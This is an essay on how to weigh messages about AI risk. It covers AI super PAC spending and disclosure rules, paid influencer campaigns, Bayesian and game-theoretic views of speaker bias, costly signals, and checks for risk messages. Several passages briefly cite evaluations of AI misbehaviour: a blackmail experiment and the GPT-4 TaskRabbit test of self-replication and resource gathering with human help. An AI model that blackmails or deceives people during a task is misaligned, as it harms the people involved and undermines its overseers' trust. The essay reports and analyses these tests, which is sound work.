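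The AI industry's super PACs may be hiding where their money goes. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) describes a complaint that the Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign finance. The group alleges that the super PACs Think Big and American Mission each sent more than 90% of their spending, over $10 million in total, to two Delaware companies registered on the same day, with mail centres as their addresses. If the allegation is right, the public can't see who made the advertisements or what else those companies bought.

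Announced sums also need checking. Innovation Council Action said in March 2026 that it would spend $100 million on Trump's AI agenda. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no record of political spending by the group. As a nonprofit, the group doesn't have to report its overall spending until it files an annual tax return.

### The campaigns compared

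| Payer | Amount | Messenger | Message | Disclosure | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build American AI | $5,000 offered per video | Lifestyle influencers | American AI is good, and a Chinese lead is a threat | Advertising label on one early post, at first without the payer's name | Strong for the offers, since recipients spoke to WIRED |
| Urban Legend's clients, mostly unknown | Unknown; fees per click or action | More than 80 accounts on X | For chip sales to China, against "woke" AI firms and "doomers" | Usually none | Good for the campaigns, fair for payment, weak for the clients |
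| Leading the Future | $125 million raised | Super PACs for each party | Candidates' loyalties, often without AI | Donors public; some contractors allegedly hidden | Strong, from official filings |
| Public First Action | $40 million from Anthropic | Super PACs for each party | Candidates' loyalties, often without AI | Anthropic's gifts public, other donors secret | Strong for Anthropic's share |
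| Frame Fellowship | Not reported | About a dozen creators | AI's effects on society, in 60% of their work | Terms known from press coverage | Strong |
| ControlAI | Not reported | YouTube channels, including SciShow | Dangers of advanced AI | ControlAI acknowledges the sponsorships | Strong |
| Future of Life Institute | $100,000 a month planned for creators | 30 creator projects | AI safety | Programme public | Strong for the programme, weaker for actual spending |
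| Tarbell Center | Reporters' salaries | Journalists in established newsrooms | The newsroom decides | Programme public; readers of an article may not know | Strong for the programme; the NBC claim comes from The Dossier |

The evidence on paid messaging by AI safety groups is strong largely because the groups told a reporter what they were doing. Their openness is to their credit, but it can make them look more active than an opponent that hires an agency and doesn't disclose it.

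### Disclosure rules and their gaps

US law treats a paid post differently depending on what it promotes. For products, the Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides require people to disclose any "material connection" to the seller that the audience would not expect, such as a fee or free goods. If OpenAI paid a creator to recommend ChatGPT, the creator would have to disclose that clearly, and the commission could act against OpenAI as well as the creator.

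The Federal Election Commission (FEC) requires a "paid for by" notice when a political committee buys advertising space on a website or app. But if the committee pays a person to post, no federal rule requires that person to disclose the payment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As influencers rise in politics, some call for tighter regulations on payments*. "The problem is that it doesn't look like an ad," says Saurav Ghosh, a former FEC enforcement lawyer now at the Campaign Legal Center, which has asked the FEC to require notices on such posts.

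The committee does have to report its spending, and a determined reader can sometimes use the filings to identify paid creators. During the 2026 race for governor, two influencers in California noticed a run of similar videos supporting the Democrat Tom Steyer and found payments to several prominent creators in his campaign's filings. Steyer's campaign calls their complaint baseless. But if a committee pays creators through an agency, the filings may show only the agency.

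Neither set of rules clearly covers messages about issues. Strahle's post promoted no particular product or candidate. The trade commission could try to argue that praise for American AI promotes the products of the companies behind it, but American AI is not a specific product that people can buy. Radio and television have stricter rules. The Communications Act of 1934 requires stations to say on air who paid for a broadcast, and Congress has never passed an equivalent for social media.

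California is one of the few places that have tried to require disclosure. Under a 2023 law, a creator who takes money for a political post must say so and name the payer, and the group that pays must tell the creator about the rule. The law covers posts about candidates and ballot measures, so it probably wouldn't apply to a video about the danger from China. The fine is at most $5,000 per violation, the same amount that Build American AI's agencies were offering for one video.

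Even an honest creator may not know who is paying for a message. In 2024 federal prosecutors alleged that employees of Russian state media had sent nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company, which used it to pay popular right-wing influencers who did not know where the money came from. Urban Legend's creators could likewise not know who its clients are. To address this, a rule would have to require the agency to disclose its client too, and it would apply to both ControlAI's sponsored videos and the campaign about China.

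## What a speaker's interest tells us about a claim

An audience can't tell whether to believe a message from knowing only who paid for it or who profits from it. In the AI dispute, people tend to treat an opponent's interest as decisive and an ally's as irrelevant. Philosophers and economists have studied how much weight a speaker's interest deserves, which depends mainly on what the speaker would have said if the facts had been different.

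### Rejecting a claim because of its origin

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Two examples are "Amodei sells AI, so AI isn't dangerous" and "investors say AI is safe, so it must be dangerous." Neither conclusion follows, because people with something to sell are sometimes right. In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis invented the name "Bulverism" for the similar habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining why he holds his view without first showing that it is false.

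People who point to a speaker's interest usually mean that the speaker's word should count for less than it otherwise would. Few argue that the speaker must be wrong, as Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) point out in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*. Giving the speaker's word less weight is often reasonable. A lawyer may tell the court that a witness shares an interest with the defendant, and patients have reason to be wary of medical researchers who take money from drug companies. Woods, in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, agrees that doubting someone's good faith in this way is not a logical mistake, as long as the doubt is provisional.

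Doubts about a speaker's motives matter more when the audience has to rely on the speaker's word. Jacob Coxon's account of private fear inside the AI laboratories depends almost entirely on trust. Anthropic's claims about the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview did too at first, but Anthropic's motives mattered much less after the British government's AI Security Institute tested the model.

Boudry and his co-authors give the example of Daryl Bem, a psychologist who published experiments that seemed to show paranormal abilities. Many sceptics distrusted the results before reading them closely, because they knew he was sympathetic to the paranormal. Other researchers then failed to replicate the results and found serious flaws in his methods. His sympathies were a good reason to look harder, but it was the failed replications that discredited the results.

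They also discuss a mother who smokes a pack a day and tells her child not to smoke. The child may fairly wonder why, if the case against smoking is so strong, her mother hasn't stopped. The mother can answer that nicotine is addictive. Cal Newport's challenge to AI companies is much like the child's question. An audience can find the companies' answer about rivals unconvincing and doubt their sincerity. But it would be a mistake to conclude that AI is safe because the people warning about it are hypocrites.

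### How far a warning should move a reader

Bayes' rule is a theorem about how evidence should change a belief, and it is easiest to use with odds. A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would give the warning if the danger is real, divided by the probability that they would give it if the danger is not real. The table applies the rule to a reader who starts with a 10% probability that the danger is real. All the probabilities in it are invented.

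| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Reader's belief after a warning | Reader's belief if the speaker declines to warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from alarm | 0.6 | 0.4 | 14% | 7% |
| Seldom raises false alarms | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% | 5% |
| Warns whatever the facts | 1 | 1 | 10% | Never happens |

For the speaker who gains from alarm, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%. The speaker who seldom raises false alarms has a ratio of 6, so the odds become 6 to 9, or 40%. Both are equally likely to warn when the danger is real, so the difference comes entirely from how often they would warn when it isn't. A financial interest makes a warning weaker evidence by making false alarms more likely.

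If a speaker would issue a warning whether or not the danger is real, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the reader's estimate stays at 10%. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral because it leaves every prior belief unchanged. A fire alarm that never stops ringing provides no information about whether there is a fire, but the building may still be burning. So a reader who decides that Anthropic would issue warnings regardless should return to their earlier estimate. Lowering it to 1% because of who gave the warnings would be an example of the genetic fallacy.

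Readers who agree about how far to trust a speaker may still disagree about the claim. If two readers both think Amodei is six times as likely to give a warning when it is true as when it is false, the warning moves one who starts at 1% to about 6%, and one who starts at 50% to about 86%. Arguing about whether Amodei is honest can't remove that difference, because it comes from what they believed beforehand.

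Nobody knows the probabilities for any actual speaker, but evidence can narrow them. The early record of the companies' leaders makes a commercial motive less likely. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author takes the extinction risk seriously and has worked with Daniel Kokotajlo on forecasts, repeats a New Yorker story about Amodei's time at OpenAI. In 2017 he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed to executives that the laboratories form a coalition to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. As Hedley remembers it, Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win. A private proposal to unreceptive colleagues is hard to explain as publicity.

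Honest speakers also raise false alarms, because they make mistakes. When a danger has no past cases to learn from, honest mistakes may cause more false alarms than greed does. Critics who focus on motive could therefore be wrong that the speakers are insincere but still right that the warnings deserve little weight.

### Ten warnings from one circle

Repeated warnings add far less evidence than independent ones. Suppose ten people, each like the speaker who gains from alarm, give the same warning. If they all reached that judgment independently, a reader's confidence in the claim should rise from 10% to 86%. If nine of them are repeating the tenth, it should rise only to 14%.

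Most circles are somewhere in between. Suppose one person warns first, and each of the other nine repeats the warning half the time and judges independently the other half. Each of the nine would then warn with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.7 if it isn't, a ratio of only 1.14. All ten warnings together bring the reader's estimate of the probability that the danger is real to about 36%. If the nine repeat the first speaker nine times out of ten, that estimate is about 17%, so the nine extra warnings add three percentage points.

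In this example, a member who declines to join in must have judged independently, since anyone repeating the first speaker would have warned. The refusal is therefore as strong evidence as it would be from a stranger. This is a good reason to pay attention when people disagree with their own side. David Sacks attacks the "doomers" and has invested in technology for years, so his admission that losing control of a superintelligence is his "biggest worry" is more informative than the same sentence from one more grantee of Dustin Moskovitz. By the same logic, a grantee who concluded that the risk was tiny would deserve careful attention.

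People who form their opinions separately can also share an error if they rely on the same evidence. Ten commentators may each think hard about Anthropic's blackmail experiment, but their opinions are all based on one experiment.

### What a biased expert can say with words alone

Much of what executives and campaigners say about extinction is cheap talk, meaning statements that speakers can make without giving anything up and that nobody can check directly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that some cheap talk can be credible even when the speaker has an interest, and that how much is credible depends on the size of the speaker's bias.

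Here is Crawford and Sobel's simplest example, with AI added as an illustration. The true level of danger, t, is between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. An expert knows t. The public doesn't, and has to choose how strict a response, y, to make. The public wants y to equal t, while the expert wants it to equal t + b, where b is the expert's bias. Everyone knows b. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual response and the one it wanted.

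Complete honesty can't last under these conditions. If the public believed every number it heard, an expert who saw a danger of 0.5 would report 0.5 + b and get exactly the response they wanted. The public knows this, so it stops believing exact numbers. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare compares this to an adviser who always wants lower interest rates and tells the decision-maker that inflation isn't a problem instead of admitting his preference.

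An expert can sometimes report a rough category credibly even when an exact number wouldn't be believed. Suppose the expert says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at c. The public responds to "low" by choosing the middle of the lower range, c/2, and to "high" by choosing the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. An expert who sees a danger of exactly c must be equally happy with either response, because otherwise the expert would misreport levels close to the line. This requires c + b to be halfway between the two responses, so c = 1/2 − 2b. The lower range is then shorter than the upper one by 4b.

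The same reasoning applies to any number of categories, N, with each range 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest range has length d, the lengths add up to Nd + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since d must be positive, N categories are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

With a bias of 0.05, three categories give 0.6, which is allowed, and four give 1.2, which is not. Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992) calculate the boundaries between the three categories. "Low" covers dangers up to 0.133, "medium" runs from there to 0.467, and "high" covers everything above. These three words remove about 80% of the average squared error the public would make with no advice. With a bias of 0.25 or more, even two categories are impossible, and the public does best to ignore whatever the expert says.

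The categories get wider in the direction of the bias. An expert who wants a strict response uses "high" for more than half of the scale, so their warnings are less precise than their reassurances. If an expert had the same amount of bias towards a weak response, "low" would cover everything up to 0.533, and their warnings would be more precise than their reassurances. If Evan Hubinger's employer makes him lean towards alarm, a reader should take his "more than 10%" to mean "high", and not worry about whether he meant 10% or 15%.

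In this example both sides are better off, on average, with more categories, so an expert who is too biased for the public to believe loses as well. Readers can't use the model to work out how much to trust Anthropic, though. It assumes that the public knows the expert's bias, but people in this dispute disagree about whether Anthropic gains or loses from alarm. It also assumes that the expert knows the true level of danger, and Geoffrey Hinton says nobody knows how to estimate it.

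### Silence about facts that people can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* models speakers who are free to lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes this case from models in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie about it. This might be because the facts are in a company's accounts or in test results that outsiders can reproduce.

Milgrom imagined a salesman who may reveal or conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them. He showed that a sensible buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman conceals, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. To see why, suppose ten AI companies have run the same safety test and each got a different score from 1 to 10. The company that scored 10 publishes its result. Readers then assume that the other nine scored 5 on average, so the company with a 9 publishes too. The same reasoning then applies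 to the company with an 8, and so on until only the worst company is left, which has nothing to gain by publishing.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that this argument fails when readers don't know whether the companies have the results, because a silent speaker may have nothing to report. The paper's example is Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general whose motives were still unclear a decade later.

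Critics complained that Anthropic's system card for Mythos gave no false-alarm rate for the software flaws the model reported. If Anthropic had measured that rate, readers should assume it was unflattering. If it never did, the omission is weaker evidence about the model, though it may suggest that Anthropic had little interest in finding out. A rule requiring companies to run a standard test and disclose that they had run it would let readers infer much more from a missing score, even if publishing the score remained voluntary.

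Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. A headline has room for about one fact. A campaigner who wants to alarm people will pick the 96% blackmail rate, and a company that wants to reassure them will pick the later score of zero. Both figures are accurate, but a reader should assume that the results left out support the speaker's case less strongly.

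Unlike Milgrom's salesman, some speakers can also have innocent reasons for silence. A company may conceal the details of a security flaw to protect its customers until it can repair the flaw. Donors to political groups on both sides may stay anonymous because they fear harassment. But an audience that assumes the worst about the secret donors to Build American AI should do the same for those behind Public First Action.

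### Costly signals

A speaker whose words alone are not convincing can send a costly signal, an act that would demand too much of someone who did not believe what it conveys. The lecture gives the standard example of a job applicant. Every applicant will claim to be good, so the employer looks at who finished college, which is harder for weak students. If college were equally hard for everyone, a degree would show nothing about ability, however difficult or expensive it was.

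*On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on work by Austen-Smith and Banks about speakers who can burn some of their own money in public as well as talk. Burning money can make more of what they say credible, even if it produces nothing useful.

Resignations are the best-known costly signals in the AI dispute, and they can bring rewards as well as costs. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that resigning with a public warning costs an employee $2 million. An employee who believes in the danger values speaking out at $5 million. One who doesn't would gain only attention, which they value at $500,000. Only the believer resigns, so the public can infer that an employee who resigns believes the warning. Now suppose that a famous resignation also leads to a book contract, a large following and a job at a well-funded nonprofit, together worth $3 million. Both employees would resign,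 and the public could no longer tell which one believed the warning, even though each gave up $2 million.

The relevant reward is the one a person could expect when they decided to act. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement before the press had reported its terms, so he could hardly have expected fame for it. Coxon could have hoped for attention but said he hadn't expected so much. Anyone who resigns now knows that one post drew more than 115 million views, so the next dramatic resignation will be weaker evidence than the earlier ones, even if the person is just as sincere.

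A donation is also weaker evidence of belief when the donor is rich. Astral Codex Ten reports that Elon Musk agreed to give $10 million to AI safety after an early conference in Puerto Rico. This shows that he took the subject seriously, but he was already a multibillionaire, so it doesn't show that he would have made a painful sacrifice for it. The same gift from almost anyone else would be overwhelming evidence of belief.

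A statement against the speaker's own interest is easier to use as evidence. American courts normally exclude second-hand testimony, but they make an exception for some statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them. To apply this idea, people need to know what the speaker stands to gain or lose. "Our AI may become powerful enough to kill everyone" is a poor example because it could frighten regulators or impress investors. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is a better one. It makes the company look less competent at what it is known for, so readers have more reason to believe it than anything else in his post.

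### Reassurance from chip makers and investors

The same arithmetic applies to people who profit from AI's growth and so have an interest in saying it is safe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the head of a chip company would reassure the public with probability 0.9 if there is no danger and 0.8 if there is. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.9, or 0.89, so a reader who starts with a 10% probability of danger should move to 9%. If the reassurance came instead from an expert with no financial interest, who would give it with probability 0.9 if there is no danger but only 0.4 if there is, the same reader should move to about 5%.

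Jensen Huang was running Nvidia, a chip maker, when he said he had never once worried about AI, so his statement gave the public very little information about the danger. The same is true of reassurances from investors such as Marc Andreessen, whose firm would lose money if strict rules slowed the start-ups it backs. These interests don't show that the speakers are wrong or insincere. It is a mistake to treat their claims as evidence for the opposite, whether by becoming more frightened because a chip maker says there is nothing to fear or by relaxing because an AI company warns of danger.

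Yann LeCun also has commercial interests, but it is harder to explain his view by them because he was dismissing the danger for years before he founded his company. An Astral Codex Ten article uses the same kind of evidence to defend Amodei and Altman, and calls commercial explanations of the warnings "clearly false". LeCun also gives technical reasons for his view, which other researchers can judge without knowing about anyone's financial interests.

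People who say AI is safe could send costly signals too. A manufacturer who offers a long warranty will pay a lot if the product is bad and very little if it is good, so the warranty is evidence that the product works. An investor who is sure that AI is safe could likewise support laws that make AI companies pay for any damage their models do, since such laws should rarely cost much if the investor is right. Opposing these laws is only weak evidence of private doubts, because companies also worry about legal fees and mistaken verdicts.

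A company's promise to pay for damage can show what it believes about the risk of hacking or fraud, but not about the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Someone who expects extinction can still bet on it by taking the money in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubted the danger, paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here in 2030. The sum is too small to prove much about what either man believes.

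## How to tell an informative message from a promotional one

A speaker's interest affects how much weight his word deserves, but a reader can also judge the message itself. The National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) called for a consumer's guide to messages about risk, to help people without technical training spot misleading or incomplete information. Its committee wanted government agencies, companies and campaign groups to pay for the guide jointly, but wanted people who spoke for the readers to control what went into it. Most of the committee's other advice was for the people who write such messages. Readers can turn much of it into questions:

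1. Does the message state a probability, a period and the conditions, or explain why it can't?
2. Does it point to evidence that an outsider can test?
3. Does it give its own limits and the best evidence against it?
4. Does it disclose who paid and what the speaker stands to gain?
5. Does the speaker tell investors, regulators and the public the same thing?
6. Does it leave the audience better able to judge, or only more afraid or more reassured?

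The committee was thinking of hazards such as pesticides and radon, so applying its advice to AI takes some judgment.

### Where the checks come from

The first check comes mainly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives everyday words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Without such a scale, one reader may take "AI could kill everyone" to mean a 1% chance and another a 40% chance.

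Under the guidance, scientists should also judge a finding separately from any earlier finding it depends on. Someone who puts the chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 at 10% may think superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by then and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does. Another person could reach the same 10% from chances of 12.5% and 80%. The two disagree about how soon superintelligence is coming and how dangerous it would be, and a government would need to know both before deciding what to do.

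In their guidance for the IPCC, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell scientists to describe the evidence and the level of agreement, instead of giving a number, when a process is poorly understood or can't be measured. They also say that "about as likely as not" should never be used to express a lack of knowledge. By these rules, most people who estimate the risk of extinction from AI probably shouldn't give a number, and Geoffrey Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to estimate it follows the rules better than Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%". I would be more lenient, because a rough number with a date is easier to argue with than "a real risk". A message therefore passes this check if it gives either a number or an honest reason for not giving one.

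The second check comes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2008), who argues that the needs of democracy justify a free press only if it aims to inform citizens accurately and in ways they can assess. The Royal Society (2014), Britain's academy of sciences, applies the same idea to research data, which it calls assessable when others can judge how reliable the data are and how competent their creators were.

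A message can disclose a great deal and still fail this check. A member of the Royal Society's study group on open data writes in *an intelligently open enterprise* (2012) that large-scale disclosure usually fails to make data intelligible or assessable, and that preparing data properly takes 1% to 10% of research funding. In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, Fischhoff (1995) notes that a surgeon about to clear an artery in a patient's neck could list many possible side effects, but only a few would affect the patient's decision. Fischhoff thinks doctors should hide nothing, but that their main duty is to make sure patients understand those few. A reader who wants to know three or four things faces the same problem with the 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

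For the third check, the National Research Council asks senders to disclose gaps in the data and significant disagreement among experts. It warns against both hiding and exaggerating uncertainty, since an audience told that everything is uncertain may conclude that any decision is arbitrary. If an estimate depends on one of several competing assumptions, the sender should name the assumption, explain the choice and show how much it changes the result. For example, a forecaster who expects an AI takeover by 2030 could give a second estimate that assumes progress slows next year.

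O'Neill proposed six principles of openness for journalists, covering payments received, payments made, the interests of owners and journalists, errors, most sources, and comments from the public. According to the University of Cambridge's *O'Neill 1*, the Leveson Inquiry into the British press endorsed all six. Errors are included because a publisher that corrects its mistakes gives readers a record to judge it by.

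The fifth check is whether a source, at about the same time, tells different audiences things that can't both be true. For example, a company might tell senators that a model is too dangerous to sell and tell customers that it is safe for the same use. The check extends a point from the National Research Council, which lists self-serving framing and earlier statements that don't support the current message among the things that make people doubt a source's accuracy. Giving a danger less space in a prospectus than in a speech is a change of emphasis, which is weaker evidence of insincerity.

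As a last check, readers can ask what they can now explain that they couldn't before. This check follows from the National Research Council's distinction between informing people and influencing them. The council notes that senders sometimes "attempt to persuade in the guise of informing". Fischhoff points out that people often care less about a numerical estimate than about how a risky process works. Someone who has read that AI may kill everyone, but not how, has learned little that would help them judge the next warning.

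Comparisons often fail this last check. Fischhoff complains that promoters of a technology choose comparisons for rhetorical effect, typically by pointing out that its risks are no greater than those of something people already do. He quotes a well-known guide to risk comparisons that warned users, in capital letters, that its own table could severely damage their credibility. Jensen Huang's comparison of AI with a microwave oven is reassuring in this way. The 2023 extinction statement does the opposite by placing AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Neither comparison indicates how large the risk from AI is.

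### The checks applied to four messages

The table applies the checks to four messages. Two raise concern about AI itself, one promotes American AI by raising concern about China, and one dismisses the concern about AI.

The first is the one-sentence extinction statement. The second is the section on "risky emergent behaviors" in OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, which describes tests by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. The third is the sample text about China that marketing agencies sent to influencers for Build American AI. The fourth is President Trump's series of posts on 14 September 2026. According to Basu, they included the word "hoax", the phrase "sick conspiracy" and a claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

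| Check | Extinction statement | GPT-4 system card | Sponsored video script | Trump's posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, period and conditions | No | Partly: describes test conditions but gives no probability | No: only things China "could" do | No: a flat denial without a date |
| Evidence an outsider can test | No | Partly: names the tester and the tasks, but leaves out prompts and human help | No | No |
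| Limits and contrary evidence | No | Yes: the model failed the main task, and the testers had an earlier version | No | No |
| Payment and interests | Partly: signatories' jobs, but not the organiser's funding | Mostly: OpenAI is plainly the publisher | No: the text reads as the speaker's own opinion | No: his shareholdings appear only in separate filings |
| Same message to every audience | Mixed: Anthropic later told investors something similar, while Sam Altman soon sounded calmer | Unclear: everyone can read the card, but private briefings are private | Partly: the group's backers also talk to lawmakers about China | Mostly: he told technology executives the same by phone |
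| Audience better able to judge | Slightly: it shows who is worried | Somewhat | Hardly | Hardly |

The extinction statement does badly partly because it is a recommendation. The National Research Council asks senders to keep a description of the risk separate from advice about what to do, and the statement contains only the advice. Its organisers kept it short to show how many experts took the danger seriously even if they disagreed about the details. The list of names does show that, but the statement doesn't explain why the signatories are worried.

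The system card does best on the checks, but it also produced the most misleading story of the four. OpenAI reported that the versions of GPT-4 that the Alignment Research Center tested were "ineffective" at copying themselves and gathering resources without human help. This was the main result, and it was reassuring, but the anecdote about the TaskRabbit worker became famous instead, and people retold it without mentioning the human help that had made it possible. A document can pass most of the checks as a whole and still contain one paragraph that fails them, and that paragraph may be the only one most people hear about.

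The same statement can pass one check and fail another. The 70% chance of extinction attributed to Marcus Williams of OpenAI came with a time frame and conditions, so it passes the first check. It fails the second because nobody can see how he arrived at 70%. Trump's posts do best on consistency, but it is easy to be consistent when making a simple claim without evidence. Even his consistency had limits, because the White House arranged an AI safety accord with six companies later that month.

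When the checks disagree, testable evidence should usually count most, since it doesn't depend on trusting the speaker. The other checks matter more when such evidence is unavailable, as it is for most claims about extinction.

### Messages that fail and are still true

The video script fails nearly every check, but its central claim is correct. China is trying hard to overtake the United States in AI, and in 2017 its government published a plan to lead the world in the field by 2030. The claim is still true when a mother is paid $5,000 to read it from a script. Trump's assurance that the robots will not be taking over may also turn out to be correct, and so may the extinction statement's claim about priorities.

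A message that fails the checks gives its audience little help in finding out whether it is true, but they can still look for help elsewhere. The National Research Council observes that judges, officials and interested citizens often learn a good deal by comparing messages they know to be biased. A viewer of the China video could look up the 2017 plan and ask whether lighter rules for American companies would change the outcome, which the script doesn't address.

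A message can pass these checks and still be wrong. The AI Impacts survey of researchers does well on most of them because anyone can read the exact questions and the response rate. Its median estimate of 10% could still be far from the truth if the respondents have no real way of knowing.

The checks are unfair to some speakers, because a company with lawyers, statisticians and a publications team can pass more of them than a person writing alone. Jacob Coxon may have had good reasons, including his former colleagues' privacy, for not naming the people whose fears he described. His post still fails the second check because readers can't test his account. This limits the post's value as evidence but is not a judgment of his character.

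### Whether labels help

Readers can allow for an attempt to persuade them only if they notice it. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright (1994) used the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people learn over the years about what advertisers want, which tactics they use and how to respond. People who recognise a tactic interpret the message differently. For example, they may see a mother's worry about her children's data as an agency's idea of what worries mothers. IBTimes UK quotes an academic who fears that people will mistake such videos for independent content, in which case they would not use this knowledge.

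Labels can help readers recognise a promotional message, but only if they see them. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans (2016) showed 242 people an online news page containing an article that an advertiser had paid for, and varied the wording and position of its disclosure label. Only 17 people recognised the article as advertising. In a second experiment, which tracked eye movements, 90% of participants looked at a label in the middle of the article, but only 40% looked at one at the top, where publishers often put it. Labels with the words "advertising" or "sponsored" worked better than vaguer ones. People who recognised the advertisement generally thought less of it.

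Martin Eisend and colleagues (2020) combined the results of many such experiments and also found that disclosure helps people recognise sponsored content and makes them somewhat more critical of the brand and the source. Most of these experiments were about consumer products. Few viewers will know what Build American AI is or who funds it, so a label that names it is harder to interpret than one that names a shoe company.

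Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely gave them suggestions. When the experimenters paid advisers for accurate estimates, the average suggestion was about $16. When they paid advisers for high estimates, it rose to about $20 if they kept the incentive secret and about $24 if they disclosed it. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once the estimators had been warned, or they may have expected the estimators to discount whatever they said. The estimators did discount the advice, but by too little, so their estimates were worse than those of people who knew nothing about the conflict.

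The coin jar experiment differs greatly from a debate over AI policy, and advisers with a reputation to protect might behave better. But it does show why disclosure is only one of the six checks. People who learn that a speaker has an interest still have to work out how much to discount what the speaker says, and most seem to do this badly.

### Inoculation and general distrust

Psychologists have also tried warning people before they see a misleading message. William McGuire proposed in the 1960s that hearing a weakened argument along with a rebuttal could protect a person's belief, much as a vaccine protects the body.

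Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on climate change with more than 2,000 Americans. Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming raised their estimate of the agreement by about 20 percentage points. The gain disappeared if people then saw a misleading petition that claimed to be signed by over 31,000 dissenting scientists. A brief warning that some groups try to mislead the public about climate change preserved about a third of the gain, and a detailed explanation of what was wrong with the petition preserved about two-thirds.

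That method requires somebody to know which misleading claim is coming. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) therefore made short videos about general tactics, such as emotionally manipulative language, scapegoating and false choices. They ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube and tested more than 22,000 users with a single question. Those who had seen a video within the past day were about 5% better at recognising the tactic. The effect is small, but the videos are cheap to show to millions of people. The question tested whether people could recognise a tactic, which is easier than deciding whether a claim that uses it is true.

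Inoculation can also make people resist accurate messages. When David Sacks tells listeners that a funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" is behind the warnings, he prepares them to dismiss the next warning before they hear it. A safety campaigner does the same by saying that everyone who disagrees works for the industry. Both teach their audiences to recognise opponents, which is less useful than teaching them to recognise bad arguments.

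Researchers can also overestimate how well training works if they test people only on false headlines, because someone who calls everything false will get a perfect score. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on games that teach people how misinformation works. They found that the games mostly made players more likely to call any headline false, without making them better at telling true headlines from false ones.

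Emma Hoes, who also ran the experiments on extinction headlines, found a similar side effect in surveys of 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. She and her colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media-literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation. All three reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the claims people usually read are false. In an invented example, a person sees 100 claims about AI, 20 of them false. Training lowers the share of false claims they believe from 50% to 40%, and the share of true claims they believe from 70% to 65%. They believe two fewer false claims but four fewer true ones, so the training does more harm than good. If half of the claims were false, the training would prevent five mistakes and cause two and a half.

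In an interview in the Holberg Prize's *What ought we do?*, O'Neill says that people should try to match their trust to trustworthiness, and their mistrust to its absence. By this standard, more suspicion is an improvement only if it is directed at untrustworthy messages. According to the University of Cambridge, she thinks the public already suffers from a culture of general suspicion, which heavy-handed transparency rules can make worse.

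Nobody has tested whether the six checks above help people judge messages about AI. A fair test would compare how well two groups, one given the checks and one not, sort an equal mix of accurate and misleading messages from each side of the dispute. I suspect the checks would at first lower trust in all messages about AI, because so few pass them.

### Fear and a feasible action

Many messages about AI try to frighten people, and campaigners disagree about whether this works. In a classic study, Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones (1965) gave Yale students leaflets about tetanus, some with alarming descriptions and pictures. The alarming leaflets made students more worried and more inclined to get vaccinated. But only about 3% of students who received just a leaflet, of either kind, got the injection, compared with 28% of those who also received a campus map with the health centre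 marked and a request to plan a time. The map made no difference to students who had read no leaflet about the danger, so students seem to have needed both.

The largest review of fear appeals, by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), is more favourable to them. The researchers combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants and found that fear appeals had a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people that they could do what it recommended and that doing so would help. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals clearly backfired.

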